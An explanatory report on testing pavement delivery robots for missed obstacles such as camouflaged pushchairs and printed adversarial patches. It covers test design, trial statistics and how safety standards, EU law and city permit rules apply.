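For a slow delivery robot, the best defence to add first is probably a motion check combined with slowing down when detection is uncertain, because it doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker might print. The alarm for strong signals takes little enough computation to add as well. Certified masking is still too slow to run on every frame, but engineers could run it on recorded images to find which objects a patch of a given size could hide.

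## How can a robot be tested for these failures before it enters a public place?

A test team can photograph difficult objects against chosen backgrounds to find where the network is weakest, then drive the complete robot at an empty pushchair or a dummy in those conditions. The photographs are cheap, and the driving runs show whether a weakness causes the robot to hit the object. To claim with reasonable confidence that the robot fails to detect fewer than 1% of pushchairs, the team needs about 300 separate approaches in which the robot detects the pushchair every time. The published trial terms for Leeds and Los Angeles do not include such a test, so the decision to run one there is largely up to the robot's maker.

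### Objects and backgrounds

The team starts by listing the people and objects the robot must never miss. For a pavement robot, these would include clean glass, pushchairs, wheelchair users, people lying on the ground, and small children standing or crouching. The team should test several examples of each type and record a separate result for each type. The pushchairs should include double seats, open frames, rain covers and dark fabrics. The team should also keep some pushchair models away from the engineers who train the network, because a network may do much better on designs it was trained on.

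Operators' safety claims are also worth testing. According to Cambridgeshire County Council's *Food delivery robots in Cambridgeshire*, Starship's robots stop at a safe distance when they recognise a wheelchair user, and a human operator takes over if the robot is unsure. The page does not mention pushchairs. Both safeguards can fail if the network confidently labels a person as pavement, so the tests should include objects and backgrounds likely to cause that error.

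Next, the team photographs each object against a matching background and a contrasting one. The table shows invented results for two pushchairs of the same model, with 100 photographs of each combination.

| Misses per 100 photographs (invented) | Grey wall | White wall |
|---|---|---|
| Grey pushchair | 30 | 4 |
| Red pushchair | 5 | 4 |

The network detects the grey pushchair in front of the white wall and the red pushchair in front of the grey wall, so it probably missed the grey pushchair 30 times because the fabric resembles the grey concrete. To find realistic matches between obstacles and backgrounds, the team can film the planned route and apply the camouflage scores by Lamdouar and colleagues. The same comparison can be made for glass, with a freshly washed pane in place of the matching wall and a dirty pane in place of the contrasting wall.

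### Light, distance and angle

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten pushchairs, six backgrounds, five kinds of light and eight viewing angles give 2,400 combinations. Photographing them all would take 120 hours at three minutes each.

A shorter plan covers every pair of conditions at least once, for example every pushchair in every kind of light and every background from every angle. It needs at least 80 combinations, the product of the two longest lists, and a good plan comes close to that. It would have included reflective strips under street lighting, the one combination the Subaru failed in the American clothing test. It could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a striped hood, a railing and low sun, so the team should add suspicious combinations of this kind by hand.

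Test lighting should match the robot's working hours. In Barnsley, the parcel company Evri began a three-month trial in February 2026 with robots designed to run day and night, according to CILT UK's *Evri Trials Autonomous Delivery Robots in Barnsley* (2026). A robot like that needs tests at dusk and in the dark, with its own lamps shining on any reflective trim.

The team should set the camera at the robot's real height and take pictures at several distances, with more pictures just beyond the point where the robot has to brake than anywhere else.

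Engineers can then alter parts of the photographs by computer, adding noise, snow or bright light to find weak spots before they go back outdoors. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues published their code for this kind of test. They report each network's loss relative to its accuracy on unaltered images:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The relative drop in accuracy measures how much the disturbance matters, but it can make a poor network look good. A network that falls from 90% to 60% loses a third of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 45% loses only a tenth but is still the less accurate of the two. The team should therefore also report the miss rate itself.

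### Random prints and computed patches

To test for patches, the team makes three covers of the same size for the pushchair's hood: one plain, one with a random print, and one with a patch computed to hide the pushchair. The random print should use the same colours as the patch. Any extra misses with the random print, compared with the plain cover, come from having a busy pattern on the hood. Only the additional misses with the computed patch, compared with the random print, come from the patch's design.

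The robot's maker has the network's weights, so it can compute a stronger patch than most outsiders could. It should account for any defence the robot uses when computing the patch, and concentrate on the distances just before braking. Engineers should also run the program that computes the patch against a network known to be vulnerable. If the patch fails there too, the program is probably at fault, as Shrestha and colleagues discovered when their decal at first seemed harmless.

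Paired runs make the comparison fairer. In each pair, the robot approaches the pushchair once when it is covered with the random print and once when it is covered with the patch, in random order and under the same conditions. Suppose the two runs end differently in 10 of 40 pairs. In nine of those 10, the robot misses only the patched pushchair, and in the other it misses only the randomly printed one. If the two covers were equally misleading, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the team can be fairly confident that the computed design matters.

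### The moving robot

The last stage tests the complete robot in a closed yard, with the software it will run in service. The pushchair is empty or holds a child-sized dummy. A soft replica protects the robot and allows tests at full speed, but it may return weaker ultrasound and radar echoes than a real pushchair, so the team should repeat some runs with a real one.

Tests have to run at the robot's top permitted speed, because a robot that passes at walking pace could still fail when moving faster. Serve and Coco told CBS News, in *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, that their robots cannot exceed 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. With the delay and braking assumed in the earlier example, a robot needs 2.3 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 1.2 metres from 1.5 m/s. If a parked pushchair comes into view at 5 metres, the network gets about 12 frames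 to detect it in time to stop, instead of 25 at the slower speed.

The pushchair should stand still in some runs, and in others cross the robot's path, approach the robot or emerge from behind a corner. The team should count contact with any part of the robot, including flags and lids. CBS News reported that a Chicago resident, Anthony Jonas, needed stitches after turning a corner, stumbling over a delivery robot and hitting an eyelid on its visibility flag.

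It also helps to run the tests twice, first with the other distance sensors disabled, to measure what the camera system achieves alone, and then with everything working as it would on the street. Remote operators should stay out of both series, because a timely intervention would hide a missed obstacle. A test engineer stands by with a stop button, and each use counts as a failure unless the log shows that the robot was already braking in time.

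After that, a supervised trial on real pavements can reveal conditions the team did not think of. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* describes a permit for this stage, which covers up to three robots for up to 180 days in limited zones and requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet (9 metres). That operator needs a remote stop button, because running 9 metres at 3 m/s takes three seconds, and a robot moving at 5 mph could travel more than 6 metres in that time.

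### What to record

The share of frames in which the detector misses an object is not enough to determine whether the robot would have hit anything. The next table compares two hypothetical runs in which a robot moves toward an object. The robot's tracker drops an object after 10 missed frames in a row.

| Record (invented) | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed before the braking point | 12 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
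| Distance at first detection | 4.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Longest run of misses | 2 frames | 12 frames |
| Outcome | Stopped 0.5 m short | Contact at 1.5 m/s |

In approach B, the robot detected the pushchair sooner but then lost it for too long. For every run, the team should record the number of misses, the highest number of consecutive misses, the distance at first detection, the point where braking began, the smallest gap and the speed at any contact. It should also keep the camera frames and the network's output.

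The margin is the distance at first detection minus the stopping distance. A robot that needs 1.2 metres to stop and first detects the pushchair at 1.5 metres has a margin of 30 centimetres. The smallest margins matter more than the average, because a few very early detections can raise the average without making the late ones any safer.

Finally, the team should run the robot on the same routes with nothing in the way and count needless stops per kilometre, because a robot that stops at everything could pass every obstacle test.

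### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose that a maker reports 9 misses in 1,000 approaches, a miss rate of 0.9%. The breakdown below is invented.

| Object (invented data) | Approaches | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| Standing children | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Pushchairs, contrasting background | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Pushchairs, matching background | 10 | 4 | 40% |
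| All | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

The robot meets a 1% miss-rate target overall but misses four in ten pushchairs that resemble their background. Adults make up 80% of the approaches, so they largely determine the average. With 250 approaches per group and the same miss rates, the average would be 11%.

Four misses in ten trials give a miss rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. That range is too wide for comparing two versions of the software, but even its lower end is far above 1%, so the maker already has enough evidence to keep the robot off the street.

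Neither average is the miss rate to expect in service, which depends on how often the robot meets each group:

street miss rate = sum over groups of (share of encounters × miss rate)

The team can estimate the shares from video of the planned route. A rare group may need its own limit even if it adds little to the total, because the same few families may live beside the grey wall and pass it every day.

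### How many trials are enough

If the robot misses a pushchair with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

No misses in 300 trials therefore support a miss rate below about 1%, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. At three minutes per approach, that is 15 hours of driving for the first claim and 150 for the second. Each miss raises the number of trials needed:

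| Misses observed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These targets must apply to each important group separately. Three hundred clean approaches to adults say nothing about pushchairs.

Even a good robot, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, has a 26% chance of failing the stricter version of this test, which allows no misses in 300 approaches. A maker may then be tempted to repeat the series until the robot passes. A robot that misses 1% of pushchairs has only a 5% chance of passing a single series, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The team should fix the number of trials in advance and publish every series. If engineers change the network after a miss, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested different software.

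A miss rate of 0.1% may still be too high for a fleet. About 100 delivery robots were operating in Chicago in spring 2026, according to GRASP Lab's article. If each had to stop for five pushchairs a day, which is a modest assumption, the fleet would miss one every two days. Other sensors would have to prevent most of those misses from becoming collisions.

### Why 300 frames are not 300 trials

A camera running at 10 frames per second records 300 frames in half a minute. If they all come from one approach to a pushchair, they show the same pushchair, wall and light, so together they are close to a single trial. One trial without a miss rules out only miss rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

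Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent frames and 1 for frames that always succeed or fail together. For *m* frames per approach,

effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Twelve approaches of 25 frames each give 300 frames, but frames from the same approach are correlated. If that correlation, ρ, is 0.8, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 15 independent trials. A test with no misses then supports a miss rate below about 18%, compared with 1% for 300 independent frames.

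Repeated approaches can overlap in the same way. Suppose the robot makes 30 approaches to each of 10 pushchair models without a failure. The 300 runs are good evidence about those 10 models in those places. But for estimating the share of models on the market that would cause trouble, the sample size is 10, and that share could still be as high as 26%. With 60 models, the limit falls to about 5%. Borrowing more models is therefore often a better use of time than repeating runs with the same one.

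### What standards and EU law require

The international standard closest to these robots is ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use. The published edition dates from 2014. A second edition reached the final approval stage in July 2025, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as a draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. The public summary covers physical contact between people and robots, and functional safety (the reliability of safety-related controls), but does not mention camouflage, patches or pushchairs. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for robots in road traffic, which could leave a gap where a delivery robot crosses a street.

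ISO 21448, published in 2022, fits the problem better but applies to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise an object. A robot maker could voluntarily adopt its method of searching for the conditions that trigger such failures and testing them. Camouflage and chance patterns clearly fall within the standard's scope, but a deliberate patch probably does not, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A maker who followed it alone could therefore test thoroughly for camouflaged objects, such as grey pushchairs, without ever testing a printed attack.

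In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A pavement robot would need the detection devices. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, which could plausibly include a printed patch. The regulation does not specify a miss rate or a test with a pushchair.

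The EU's AI Act comes closest to mentioning patches. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples"). *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules, including this one, to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

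A delivery robot would most likely come under the later date, if the duty applies to it at all. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", but it is debatable whether that includes a network whose weights stay fixed after sale. Lawmakers negotiating the Omnibus also considered removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and setting its AI requirements under machinery law instead. A maker therefore has to check the amended texts to find out which duties apply to a particular robot.

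### What cities require before a trial

In 2022, Leeds City Council gave Starship permission for a three-month trial in one residential area, with further approval needed for an extension. Officials recognised that no national law governed the robots and that their legal position on footpaths was unclear. They consulted disability groups, held live demonstrations, planned surveys and kept the option of changing routes during the trial. The decision record does not mention any test of obstacle detection, or camouflage, patches or pushchairs. The council's 2023 record describes plans for six-month trials in three more neighbourhoods under the existing agreements.

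Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in May 2026 that the UK government had not approved any pavement robot operations and planned a new vehicle category that would include them (Lightwood, 2026, *Delivery Services*). Another minister, Lord Hendy, wrote that the robots probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles and that no court has tested whether their use is legal (Hendy, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*). Some operators start without the local council's agreement. In Sheffield, Starship set up a robot hub without telling the council's transport officers, according to the walking charity Living Streets in *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026).

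Los Angeles has more detailed rules. The city transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) limits robots to a weight of 100 pounds (45 kilograms) and a speed of 5 mph on pavements. It also requires lights visible from 300 feet and at least $1 million of liability insurance. Operators must report collisions and any hacking of a robot's systems. The rules do not mention camouflage, patches or pushchairs, and a poster that misleads a camera probably would not count as hacking.

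When Chicago's city council approved a trial of delivery robots, the city's transport department said it would assess during the trial whether the robots could operate safely (City of Chicago, 2022, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*). Companies must report injuries, but a near miss with a pushchair could go unreported because it injures no one. More recent proposals in Miami-Dade County concern speed, idling and where robots may operate (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*).

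Los Angeles could run a basic check when operators show city staff a demonstration robot, which LADOT already requires before it approves a permit. Staff could put an empty grey pushchair in front of a grey wall and ask the operator to drive the robot at it. Five stops in five runs would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%, so the demonstration could expose only a gross failure. To measure performance more precisely, the city would need the operator's full test records, broken down by object and background.
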